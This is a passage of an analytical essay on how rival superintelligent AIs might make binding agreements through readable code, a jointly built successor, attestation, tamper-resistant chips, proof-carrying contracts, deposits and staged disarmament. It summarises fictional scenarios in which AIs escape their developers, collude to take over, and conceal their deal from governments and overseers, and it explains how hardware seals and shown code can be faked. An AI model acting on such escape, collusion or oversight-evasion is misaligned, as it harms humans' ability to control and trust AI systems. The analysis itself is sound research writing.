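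The most practical reply is that an AI can submit a much simpler program in its place, one that is easy to understand and controls whatever the treaty covers. Oesterheld's example is a charity that uses an AI system to manage its donations and publishes the code that decides where the money goes. Two superintelligences could likewise each write a short program that controls their own weapons and uses them only if the other side breaks the treaty. Proving how such a program will behave could be quite easy. An AI would also have a strong reason to write one, because a FairBot defects against any program it can't prove will cooperate.

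But the proof covers only the representative. If B's representative controls all of B's known missiles, A can be sure about those missiles, but B may build others. The representative must also be able to tell whether A has broken the treaty. Even a simple rule such as "attack if the other side attacks" is hard to apply when the evidence is a failed power station that might have been sabotaged. The representative becomes more like the neural network it was supposed to replace as it needs more judgement.

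### The code shown may not be the code that runs

B could show A the code of a real FairBot but run a program that always defects. A's program would correctly prove that the FairBot would cooperate, so A would cooperate and get 0 while B got 3. However intelligent A was, it couldn't discover the trick by studying the code, because the code it was shown has nothing wrong with it.

Duclaux and colleagues studied the case where each side can always change what its program does without changing what the other side sees. They proved that, if neither side chooses its program at random, the possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both sides defect, just as they would if neither had read any code.

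A doesn't need to be certain, but how confident it must be depends on what it would lose if B betrayed it. Suppose A gets 1 by refusing to trust B and 2 if both keep the peace. If betrayal would leave A with 0, trusting B is worthwhile if the chance that B's code is fake is below 50 per cent. If betrayal would destroy A, which it values at −10, that chance has to be below about 8 per cent. B also knows what A can check, and can tailor the fake to those checks.

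So A needs evidence about B's machines as well as B's code. It has to know which program is running on the computers that control B's weapons, and that no other computer can overrule them. Remote attestation might establish the first, but the second requires physically inspecting the equipment, which is slow however fast the AIs can read.

The check also has to continue for as long as the treaty lasts, because an AI that is improving itself will keep changing its code. This problem doesn't arise in a program game, which ends after one move. Either A inspects every important change before B makes it, or B leaves its simple representative in charge of the weapons permanently. But that representative would stay the same while B became more capable of finding a way around it.

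## Making promises credible by building a joint successor

In the merger that Dai proposed, A and B would hand everything over to a new AI, the joint successor, and shut down. Neither would remain to break the agreement, so they would not have to keep checking each other's code for as long as the treaty lasts.

### How the procedure works

1. A and B bargain over the successor's design, including its goals.
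2. They build it at a site both can watch, and each checks that the machine matches the design.
3. They transfer all their resources to it, including computers, weapons and information.
4. They shut down, and the successor pursues the agreed goals.

Dai thought that checking a new machine during construction would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He did not argue for this at length, but it is plausible because B has controlled its own hardware since before A met it. A would have to rule out every hidden component and every other computer that might overrule the one it inspects. A machine that A helped to assemble would not have been under B's sole control. People who later debated the idea on internet forums called it secure joint construction. An AI could also use this technique without merging, by rebuilding itself from scratch while the other side watches.

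Dai expected merging to suit AIs better than firms because AIs would have to check their successor's goals only once, while a firm's owners have to keep supervising its managers. A later post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, points out that copies of a single AI could get some of the same savings without combining utility functions, if they all served the same person. But that would not settle a conflict between AIs that serve different people or want different things.

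Forum users also developed a simple model of the procedure. Each player submits the text of a program to a trusted construction service, which builds one machine for each different text it receives. Each player then decides whether to transfer its resources to the machine, which then makes that player's moves. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and both submit a program that cooperates if everyone has transferred and defects otherwise. If both transfer, each gets 2. If B doesn't transfer, the machine defects on A's behalf, so B gets at most 1. Neither player gains by departing from the plan, so the plan is a Nash equilibrium.

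A joint machine can enforce essentially the same outcomes as separate programs that read each other's code. Its one advantage is that it makes every move, so it can make one random choice and act on the result for both sides, whereas separate programs need a source of random numbers they all trust.

One critic objected that the procedure doesn't make bargaining easier. The reply was that it is meant to replace the court that would enforce a contract, and that the parties still have to negotiate the contract themselves.

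### What the successor would do with two sets of goals

In the simplest version, the successor maximises a weighted sum of the two utility functions,

w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B,

where w is A's weight. Suppose the paperclip maker and the thumbtack maker have 20 planets to share. Each of the first ten could produce 3 units of paperclips or 1 unit of thumbtacks. Each of the other ten could produce 1 unit of paperclips or 3 units of thumbtacks. If each side takes half of each kind, A makes 20 units of paperclips and B makes 20 units of thumbtacks. A successor with equal weights would use the first ten planets for paperclips and the rest for thumbtacks, and make 30 units of each.

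The two AIs could get the same result by swapping planets, but they would have to negotiate the swaps, trust each other to honour them, and still defend a border. Alexander, who called this kind of merger a values handshake, added that a single successor would present a united front to any third party.

However, a successor that simply gave paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4 would not produce the 60-40 mix that Alexander described, because the weights are not shares of output. In this example, the successor makes 30 units of each product whenever A's weight is between 0.25 and 0.75. At 0.8, it uses every planet for paperclips and makes no thumbtacks. If all the planets suited both products equally well, even a weight of 0.6 would produce only paperclips, because making paperclips on any planet would add more to the sum than making thumbtacks there.

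The parties can fix this by giving the successor a different formula. If x is the fraction of the universe that becomes paperclips, a successor that maximises

0.6 × ln(x) + 0.4 × ln(1 − x)

will choose x = 0.6. The logarithms make each extra paperclip count for less as the total grows, so the successor never gives everything to one side.

This doesn't work if each side needs more than half of the universe to get anything it wants. In an example from Dai's follow-up message, one AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same goal for staples. At most one can succeed, and both might fail if they fight. A successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge.

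Both AIs might accept a successor that tossed a coin to choose its goal. But no agent that maximises expected utility strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, because the value of the toss is their average. This is why Dai remarked that two rational AIs might agree only to an irrational successor. In practice, they could make the toss the successor's first action, after they had handed over their resources, because the loser of an earlier toss could still back out.

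### When the parties disagree about the facts

A successor also needs beliefs, and averaging the parties' beliefs can stop them from merging. Dai imagined two AIs that find an alien safe. Each attempt to open it costs $1, which they could spend on something else worth 2 units of utility. The contents are worth 3 units to each. Each is 90 per cent sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. If they stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own guess. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a probability of only 0.45, making an attempt worth 1.35, so it would spend the dollar elsewhere. The AIs can foresee this, so they don't merge.

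Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what an efficient successor would do instead. In his example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Half a cake is worth 20 to each of them and a whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. Neither cares about the colour.

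If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27.

Both therefore prefer the second plan, which is in effect a bet on the cake's colour. No robot with fixed weights can carry it out, because such a robot divides the cake the same way whatever the colour. It gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below 1/3, cuts the cake in half if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3.

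Critch proved that, for some starting weights, an efficient successor must always choose the action that maximises

w_A × P_A × E_A + w_B × P_B × E_B.

P_A is the probability that A's original beliefs gave to everything the successor has observed so far, and E_A is the utility A would expect from the action after updating those beliefs on the same observations. P_B and E_B are the same for B. The successor therefore judges what is good for A by A's beliefs and what is good for B by B's, rather than averaging the two sets of beliefs, and it gives more weight to whichever side's beliefs better predicted its observations. With equal starting weights, a red cake shifts the balance to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour, so she gets all of it.

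Small disagreements can have large effects over time. Suppose A is certain that each of a series of independent sensor readings has a 60 per cent chance of being high, while B is certain that the chance is 50 per cent. If they start with equal weights and 60 of the first 100 readings are high, A's weight rises to about 88 per cent. If 300 of the first 500 are high, B's weight falls below 0.01 per cent.

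When both sides have the same beliefs, P_A and P_B are always equal and the weights never change. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) identifies this special case with a well-known theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, which supports using a fixed weighted sum. Two superintelligences with the same evidence might well agree about most things. Changing weights matter if the two started from different assumptions and the evidence hasn't yet settled which are right. This seems more likely for AIs from separate civilisations.

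The bet is efficient only by the beliefs the parties held when they made it. If red and green were equally likely, it would be worth 15 to each party on average, less than the 20 from cutting the cake in half. And once the robot has seen the cake, the loser will want to cancel. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if the parties are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. A successor that already holds all the resources solves that problem, because the loser has none left to fight it with.

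Critch listed other gaps in the result. Giving everything to A is also efficient, so the theorem does not guarantee that B does better than it would without a deal. The theorem also assumes that both sides know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If B has seen evidence that A hasn't, A should want to learn from B first, and might give up some of its weight in exchange. The parties might also lie about their beliefs, or about how well they would do alone.

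### What could go wrong during the merger

All of this assumes that A and B can give the successor the goals they agreed on. If its goals were written out as a formula in its code, each side could read them. If it is a neural network, A can watch the construction to confirm that both sides used the agreed data and training method, but this doesn't show what goals the network has learned. A and B would then face the alignment problem, as human developers do with AI systems today.

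A failed successor could be worse for both sides than a war. Suppose war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, as in the earlier example, and a successor that works would give them 0.6 and 0.4. If a faulty one would give them nothing, A should agree only if it is at least 83 per cent sure the successor will work, and B only if it is at least 75 per cent sure.

B might also deliberately propose a design with a weakness that only B understands and that later turns the successor towards B's goals. In one forum debate, a sceptic with business experience said that almost every deal he had seen involved some cheating, and that the method was new every time. A defender of mergers answered that superintelligent AIs could devise a very secure process without human help. That may be true, but they would be equally good at devising new ways to cheat. The defender's more useful suggestion was to design the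 process so that any departure from it helps the other side, which would mean A didn't need proof that B was honest.

The same idea helps with the handover, which is dangerous because the first side to give up its weapons may be open to attack by the other. A and B can program the successor so that if B fails to transfer its resources, the successor acts exactly as A would have, and if A fails to, it acts exactly as B would have. It starts to share only when both have finished their transfers. If A transfers and B doesn't, the successor still uses A's resources to fight for A. Both sides can also transfer in small steps, so that neither is ever far ahead.

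This protection fails if control of the weapons lapses for a moment during the transfer and a first strike would be decisive. Some things, such as a legal privilege or a single command system, cannot be transferred in small steps. Either side might also break its promise to shut down at the same moment as the other, although it would gain little by doing so if the successor already controlled everything else.

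B might also secretly keep something back, but this would do less harm in a merger than in a disarmament treaty. Suppose A and B each have 50 units of weapons and B hides 5. If both had agreed to destroy their weapons, B would have 5 units and A would have none. In a merger, the successor would have 95 and B would have 5. A hidden army would therefore have to be very large to be worth keeping. A hidden weapon that could defeat any number of ordinary ones would still be a serious threat, and so would a hidden copy of B that could wait for centuries.

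Forum participants also considered using the successor to handle secrets before the merger. If A claims to have a secret weapon, B can build a successor while A watches, and commit it to giving A a larger share if the claim proves true. A critic replied that B would have to reveal the successor's code, and with it perhaps B's own secrets. In that case, the two sides would need something like a merged AI just to begin bargaining. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggested keeping secrets and strategy in separate modules, which might avoid this problem.

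Whether merging AIs need a trusted third party depends on how they merge. Joint construction is meant to avoid the need for one, because each side watches the other. But both must be able to inspect everything at the site, and neither can be in a position to seize it. Dai also considered minds that can't build a successor but can modify themselves to share a common goal. They might need a third party to verify the changes. As more of them combined, fewer outsiders would remain, and the last two groups would have nobody to ask. He therefore thought the merging might stop just short of a single agent.

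Both AIs or their representatives also have to be present where the successor is built. AIs in different galaxies would have to send representatives to a common site, which could take millions of years. Rivals on Earth could start much sooner, but they would still have to build or convert physical machines.

### A fictional case: Consensus-1

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about advanced AI, explores how such a deal might happen in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a work of fiction. In the story, three AIs come close to war in December 2027. Elara-3 is loyal to the United States and its allies, Agent-4 has escaped from an American company, and Deep-2 has gained control of much of China's military technology. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would like to take over the world together, but they put their chance of success at 10 per cent and expect it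 to fall as Elara-3 improves.

Deep-2 and Agent-4 contact Elara-3 and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. The three settle on 50 per cent of space for Deep-2, 25 per cent for Agent-4, and 25 per cent for Elara-3 to manage for the United States and its allies. Elara-3's side would probably win a war, but it accepts a minority share because it wants to avoid mass deaths and dislikes risk. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of a stronger government.

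To enforce the deal, Agent-4 and Deep-2 design a new AI called Consensus-1. Publicly, its job is to enforce an arms control treaty between governments. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough chips that can run nothing else takes nearly a year. In the meantime, the governments shut down about 90 per cent of the computing power used for AI and cut the high-speed cables between many of the remaining chips. They also search for hidden data centres and biological weapons. The treaty could collapse at any point during these months, and if it does, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are ready to return to their takeover plans.

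In the story, the AIs agree on terms and governments sign the treaty within a month, but the agreement becomes binding only gradually over the following year. Even then, the three AIs are not entirely confident that Consensus-1 has the goals they meant to give it, though the story assumes it does.

An earlier deal in the same story works without a joint successor. Chinese hackers steal a copy of Agent-4, which joins forces with Deep-2's predecessor, and hundreds of thousands of copies of the two work together throughout a Chinese company. They keep cooperating because neither can seize power alone. This kind of commitment can start almost immediately, but it lasts only as long as each needs the other.

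The scenario is not evidence that AIs would behave this way. Its author chose the version in which the deal holds partly because it was easier to model, and he thought a collapse was also plausible. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and another in which Consensus-1 protected the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. He wasn't sure whether these problems revealed something about the world or only his lack of imagination, since he had taken the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project. Another member of the group found the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but said similar things happen quite often in its role-playing exercises.

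### Could unequal AIs make such a deal?

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American AI, Agent-5, and its weaker Chinese rival, named DeepCent after its developer, jointly build a successor whose values are a mixture of their own. This is closer to a values handshake than the deal in the 2026 story, where the original AIs survive, keep their own goals, and rely on Consensus-1 to protect their shares. Such an enforcer has to understand the treaty's terms, but it doesn't need a copy of anyone's values.

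Gatlen Culp, in a response to *AI 2027*, called the cooperation in the race ending implausible. He accepted that both AIs might want a deal, and gave about a 70 per cent chance that DeepCent has enough influence to make one worthwhile, but he doubted that they could carry it out. If Agent-5 is much more capable, DeepCent can't tell whether Agent-5 is secretly designing the successor to serve itself. Culp compared this to the used-car market, where buyers who can't spot a bad car won't pay the full price of a good one.

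Culp also doubted that the AIs could combine their values. An AI's values may be spread throughout its network, with no separate part to remove and install elsewhere. He thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values accurately. By then, human overseers might have become suspicious, or someone might have built a stronger AI. He described all these figures as intuitions.

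Culp suggested a lottery instead. Suppose that if the two AIs fought, Agent-5 would have a 40 per cent chance of winning and DeepCent 10 per cent, with a 50 per cent chance that both were destroyed. They could agree to delete one of them at random, with an 80 per cent chance of survival for Agent-5 and 20 per cent for DeepCent. This would double each side's chances and avoid combining their values. But enforcement is again the problem because, as Culp noted, there is no stronger third party to make sure that the loser is deleted.

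His numbers also show that the objection to a joint successor is most serious when war is unlikely to destroy both sides. Agent-5 would do better than war with anything above 40 per cent of the prize, so an honest Agent-5 could offer DeepCent nearly 60 per cent. War gives DeepCent a 10 per cent chance of winning everything. If each side's utility is proportional to its share, DeepCent should accept that offer unless it thinks there is more than about an 83 per cent chance that Agent-5 has rigged the successor. If the chance of mutual destruction were only 10 per cent, and Agent-5 were still four times as likely to win as DeepCent, war would give Agent-5 a 72 per cent chance of winning and DeepCent an 18 per cent chance. Agent-5 could then offer at most 28 per cent, and DeepCent should refuse if it thinks the chance of a rigged successor is above about 36 per cent. A weaker AI might therefore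 accept a successor it can't fully check if war would probably destroy both sides, but it would need much better evidence if the stronger side could win without much damage.

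## Making promises credible with hardware, cryptography and deposits

A and B both have to shut down to form a joint successor. If they would rather survive, each could keep its own resources and have the treaty enforced by machines that neither can override. Most ways of doing this require each side to know which program the other's computers are really running.

### Remote attestation

Suppose A wants a remote attestation, the signed statement described earlier, that one of B's computers is running a treaty program they have agreed on.

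1. When the manufacturer makes B's chip, it puts a secret key inside and certifies a matching public key. Only the secret key can produce the chip's signature, but anyone can check the signature with the public key.
2. The chip measures the program as it loads, which means calculating a short fingerprint of the code. Changing even one character of the code would change the fingerprint.
3. A sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
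4. The chip signs the fingerprint together with this number and sends both back.
5. A checks that the signature comes from a certified chip and that the fingerprint matches the agreed program. The random number shows that B isn't replaying an old statement.

This takes one exchange of messages, or about 133 milliseconds between opposite sides of the Earth, and thousands of chips could respond at the same time.

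If nobody has tampered with the chip or extracted its key, A now knows that a genuine chip loaded exactly this program. A still has to read the code to establish whether the program is safe. It learns nothing about B's other computers, or about whether the data B feeds into the program are true.

B also controls what comes out of its own computer. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem for AI agents that run on someone else's machines, after cases in which developers had impersonated their own agents for money. Its method attaches evidence to each output that the declared agent produced it, using either trusted hardware or certified records of the agent's web traffic. In its tests, the certified records typically added an overhead of less than three times that of an ordinary request. But the machine's owner can still delay or selectively withhold outputs.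 If B's treaty program has to report missile tests, A can be sure that the reports it receives are genuine, but not that it receives them all. A could demand a report every minute and treat silence as a breach, but silence might also mean a broken cable.

### Chips their owners cannot unlock

An attestation describes what a chip is running now, but B could load another program a second later. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed chips that could also bind their owner's future actions. The proposal was meant for governments that would restrict their AI development only if their rivals did the same. Each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a second processor, which monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip and can block operations that break a set of rules. Tampering with the enclosure wipes the signing key and can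 destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

One proposed use is a binding commitment, in which the owner locks its chips to a set of rules for a fixed term and cannot undo the lock. The chips can prove to others that the lock is in place. Suppose A and B each lock 1,000 chips for a year to a rule against training any AI above a certain size. If both also promise to renew six months before the lock expires, each will have six months' warning if the other intends to leave.

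The same chips could help show that something has not happened. If B's 1,000 chips keep signed records of all their work, and those records account for their full capacity, B had no room on them for a secret project. The speed of light provides another check. If one of B's chips answers a signal from A's station within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. B could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but however intelligent B is, it can't make the chip seem closer unless it has copied the chip's key to another machine.

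None of this covers chips without the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to make chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing ordinary ones. In their simple model, an agreement would be stable if the other side would notice quickly enough to keep the defector's chance of winning at or below 75 per cent, if developing AI without coordination carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and if winning was worth less than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. At those limits, defecting is worth about as much as staying (0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01), assuming losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. Two AIs that each wanted the whole universe might value victory at far more than 1.5 times the existing balance.

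The proposal was a design that still needed years of development. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible but expected early versions to compromise on security.

### Proving that each action is allowed

Whoever writes a list of permitted actions has to foresee every way an agent might misuse them, which is hard if the agent is more inventive than the writer. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) instead have the parties state only what must remain true, such as a spending limit. The agent can attempt anything, but it has to attach a mathematical proof that the action will respect the agreement. A separate system called the Airlock checks the proof and performs the action only if the proof is correct. Since proofs are usually easier to check than to find, a fairly simple Airlock can control a very intelligent agent.

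In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a trip for at most 2,000 euros. Suppose the agent has already committed 900 euros and asks to book a hotel for 1,050, plus a fee of up to 60. The Airlock itself writes the statement the agent must prove, which is that total spending will stay within 2,000 euros whatever the fee is. Spending could reach 2,010, so the statement is false and no valid proof exists. The Airlock rejects the request and returns the reason. If the agent finds a room for 1,000 euros instead, spending can't exceed 1,960, so the agent can prove the statement and the booking goes ahead. The Airlock doesn't have to determine whether the first request was a mistake or an attempt to cheat.

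The Airlock also holds 300 euros in escrow, meaning that it keeps the money as a third party until the work is done. When the agent proves that it has booked three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the agency, and the family cannot block the payment. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets its money back.

Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the agreed conditions hold throughout a contract, whatever the agent requests. They wrote the definitions and proofs in Lean, so a computer can check them. They have not yet measured how useful the system is in practice, which would mean testing whether agents can find the proofs in time, what resources this takes, and whether the contracts match what the parties meant. The results cover one acting agent under one contract, while a treaty would have to control at least two agents.

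The theorem assumes that the Airlock runs as specified and that its description of each action includes everything the action could cause. For the guarantee to extend from the Airlock's records to the real world, those records must also be accurate. And the agent must have no other way to affect the things the contract protects. An engineer can arrange this for an AI travel agent by running it in isolation, but a superintelligence with its own factories has many other ways to act. Two such AIs could still use an Airlock for narrower purposes. If it held the only launch codes for both sides' existing missiles, neither side could fire one of them without proving that the treaty allowed it, though B could still build new missiles that need no code.

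The wording of the contract is another weak point. A travel contract could require a flight and a hotel without requiring that their dates match, so every booking could pass the check and the trip still be useless. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that a party might propose clauses that look consistent but favour it. A superintelligence would be very good at writing such clauses, though its equally intelligent opponent would be looking for them.

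### Deposits

A treaty does not have to make a breach impossible if the offender would lose more than it gained. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, defecting always raises a player's payoff by 1. Suppose A and B each place a deposit of 1.5 in escrow and lose it if they defect. Defecting against a cooperator now gives 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating, and defecting against a defector gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, less than the 0 from cooperating. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, and neither has to read the other's code.

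The deposit must be larger if a breach might go unnoticed. If the escrow detects only half of all breaches, a defector loses 0.75 on average from a deposit of 1.5, so the deposit has to exceed 2 to deter defection. Some promises are easier to check than others. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that an observer can check afterwards from what the players did, such as a promise never to take a certain action. A promise not to research a certain weapon would be much harder to check.

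The parties also need someone or something to hold the deposits. One candidate is a smart contract, a program that holds assets and releases them according to its code. It runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain so that no single owner can change the outcome. AI agents already use such infrastructure. The current version of *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports about 530,000 agent identities registered under one blockchain standard, and about 433,000 payments under another on a single network, by September 2026. The sums are still limited.

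A treaty between superintelligences would need much larger deposits. If A holds 60 per cent of the prize and a surprise attack would certainly win it the other 40 per cent, A's deposit would have to be worth more than that 40 per cent, ignoring the damage from fighting. That is more than two-thirds of everything A has. An attacker that won might also capture the computers that run the blockchain and take its deposit back. Money would be a poor deposit if the war left nothing to buy.

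A deposit that destroys itself would avoid the risk of capture. For example, A and B could each put up some of their sealed chips, set to blow their fuses after a breach. This is conjecture, and a false alarm would destroy the chips of a side that had kept its word.

### Giving up a little at a time

Exchanging things in stages reduces the deposit that each side needs. Suppose A and B agree to swap 100 chips each. If A hands over all its chips first, B could keep them and send nothing, so B's deposit must be worth more than 100 chips. If they take turns handing over one chip at a time, neither is ever more than one chip ahead, so a deposit worth two chips is enough.

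Without deposits, an agreement carried out in stages can fail because of its last stage. In *Disarmament Games*, Deng and Conitzer (2017) examined a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The players take turns lowering the maximum probability with which they can defect. The player due to make the final reduction gains nothing from it, so it refuses. The other player foresees this and refuses to make the previous reduction, and by the same reasoning neither player starts.

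Deng and Conitzer solve this by hiding which step is the last. After each reduction, a random draw decides whether the process stops. If the chance of stopping is 10 per cent each time, there is an equilibrium in which both players keep halving their limits. The player who goes first then expects about 2.4 and the other about 2.8, instead of 1 each. As the chance of stopping shrinks towards zero, both expect nearly 3. More generally, they prove that players who can lower their limits gradually can do at least as well as in any outcome of the game that gives each of them more than it could secure alone.

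Keeping a weapon for retaliation until the end can also make disarmament safe. In an example from Deng and Conitzer (2018), in *Disarmament Games with Resources*, A and B each have two weapons. The first gains its user 1 and costs the victim 2. The second gains its user nothing and also costs the victim 2. Without disarmament, the best equilibrium is for both to use only the first weapon, which leaves each with −1. They can instead disarm in three steps:

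1. A gives up its first weapon.
2. B gives up both of its weapons.
3. A gives up its second weapon.

If B stops after step 1 and attacks, A can retaliate with its second weapon, so B gets at most 1 − 2 = −1. If B continues, both get 0. A has no reason to refuse the final step, because it gains nothing by keeping its remaining weapon.

A safe order may be hard to find when each side has many different weapons. Deng and Conitzer proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. The problem becomes much easier if the parties can give up fractions of a weapon, for example by dismantling some missiles of each type. They can then get close to any desirable outcome without needing an enormous number of rounds. But nobody disarming is also always an equilibrium, so the parties still have to agree to start.

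Committing in stages would also help with sealed chips. Petrie and colleagues note that building "I will commit if you commit" into the chips themselves is difficult, and suggest that the parties instead take turns locking some of their chips. Ten turns between opposite sides of the Earth would take less than a second of signalling. Dismantling missiles in ten rounds would take as long as the physical work, and both sides would have to check at every stage that the missiles were gone.

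### Whether the seals would hold

In 2025, several academic teams showed that a person with physical access to a server could defeat the trusted hardware in widely used Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost about $1,000 or less. Some teams recovered the keys that sign attestations, which would let an attacker sign false ones. Neither company had designed these products to withstand such physical attacks. But B would have physical access to its own computers and a reason to cheat. The enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose is meant to prevent such attacks even by governments, but nobody has shown that it can.

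Even a very small chance of failure matters if B has many chips and needs to break only one. If each of 100 chips independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 9.5 per cent. In the earlier example, where betrayal would destroy A, A could tolerate a risk of only about 8 per cent. Requiring two chips from different manufacturers to approve every action would reduce the risk to about 0.01 per cent, but only if the two chips fail independently, and a superintelligence that found a way into one might well find a way into the other.

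The manufacturer could also keep copies of the secret keys or build in a hidden weakness. If B controls the factory, A has little reason to trust the chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest open designs, monitored factories, and taking some finished chips apart to compare them with the design. If 1 per cent of the chips are rigged and inspectors can always recognise a rigged one, dismantling 300 chosen at random will find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. If only one chip in 10,000 is rigged, the same inspection has a 3 per cent chance of finding one.

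Some treaty terms depend on facts that no chip can measure. For example, a chip used to search for weaknesses in a computer system can't detect whether its owner will repair them or exploit them. A and B would have to replace such terms with measurable ones, such as a limit on total computing power, which might forbid harmless work and still allow some harmful work.

Nobody knows whether any seal would hold against a superintelligence. Grigor and colleagues assume that the dishonest owner of a machine can't break standard cryptography. This is reasonable today, but no one has proved that forging these signatures is hard, and a superintelligence might discover a fast method. The seal's designer could also be superintelligent, but B would hold the sealed chip for as long as the treaty lasted, and breaking the seal once might be enough. The speed-of-light check is more secure because it relies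 on a law of physics, though it also depends on the key staying secret.

### What has to exist before the parties meet

All of these methods could work quickly once the right equipment was in place, but much of it would take months or years to build.

| Method | What can happen within moments | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Exchanging and checking signed statements | Chips with keys from a maker both sides trust |
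| Sealed chips | Locking them to agreed rules | Tamper-resistant enclosures and inspected factories |
| Proof-carrying contracts | Signing a prepared contract and checking simple proofs | An Airlock that already controls whatever the contract covers |
| Deposits | Transferring digital assets into escrow | Something both sides value, and a holder neither can overpower |
| Staged exchange | Swapping data or locking chips in turns | A way to confirm each step |

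AIs from separate civilisations would have no manufacturer, currency or escrow in common. They could understand each other's mathematics, but they would have to build trusted hardware together, much as they would have to build a joint successor. Rival AIs on Earth would be in a better position, because they might already run on chips from the same few companies and could use existing payment systems. Whether they could bind themselves within moments would therefore depend partly on the hardware and payment systems people had set up before the AIs met.

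## How racing to commit can cause conflict, and the proposed remedies

Readable code, joint successors and sealed chips would make both promises and threats more believable. An AI that can bind itself to keep a treaty can also bind itself to fight unless it gets 80 per cent of the prize. Its rival may do the same before either learns what the other has demanded. In the carpet sale described earlier, the bargainers only pretended to be stubborn and eventually gave in, which an AI that has really bound itself cannot do.

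Game theorists study this problem with the game of chicken, in which two drivers, A and B, head straight for each other. Each can dare (keep going) or swerve. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A dares | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

A should dare if it expects B to swerve, and swerve if it expects B to dare. A therefore has a reason to make itself unable to swerve. If A throws its steering wheel out of the window and B sees this, B does best to swerve, so A gets 5 and B gets 1. But B can do the same, and if both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash. In a treaty negotiation, daring means insisting on a favourable split, swerving means settling for less, and crashing means war.

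### Why each side hurries to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that advanced AIs could come into conflict by racing to commit. He considered agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose. He called such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. When two of them meet, the first to bind itself can dictate terms to the other.

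Committing "first" here means committing before learning what the other side has done, regardless of which side commits earlier in time. A can learn what B has done just by thinking. If A considers carefully how B reasons and concludes that B has probably bound itself to demand 80 per cent, A has a reason to accept 20. A would have done better to commit before thinking about B at all. Each side therefore has an incentive to bind itself early, when it knows least about the other and has thought least about bargaining.

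In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in an all-out war. In the earlier steel example, the two rules differ by only 1.67 tonnes out of ten. Neither AI set out to exploit anyone, but being able to negotiate quickly doesn't help them, because both have already given up the ability to compromise.

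The same thing could happen during a very fast first contact. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, published a research agenda in April 2026 with an example of two AIs, A and B, that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they find out. AIs on opposite sides of the Earth would get no warning if they acted within 67 milliseconds of each other, before any signal could arrive. A could add an escape clause that withdraws its demand if B has made an incompatible one. But if B expected this, it could safely demand more, so A may prefer to leave the clause out.

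Kokotajlo considered several objections. One is that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would foresee the disaster. He replied that it would also see the danger of letting the other side commit first, so it might bind itself while it was much less wise than it would later become. Another is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replied that people find it hard to make themselves carry out a terrible threat. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and she was lucky that she could not bind herself to do it. An AI could bind itself by altering its code. Other AIs would also find its threats easier to believe, and some AIs would be hard to retaliate against. He did not claim that disastrous commitments were the default outcome, only that the stakes justified much more work on preventing them.

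### What economic models add

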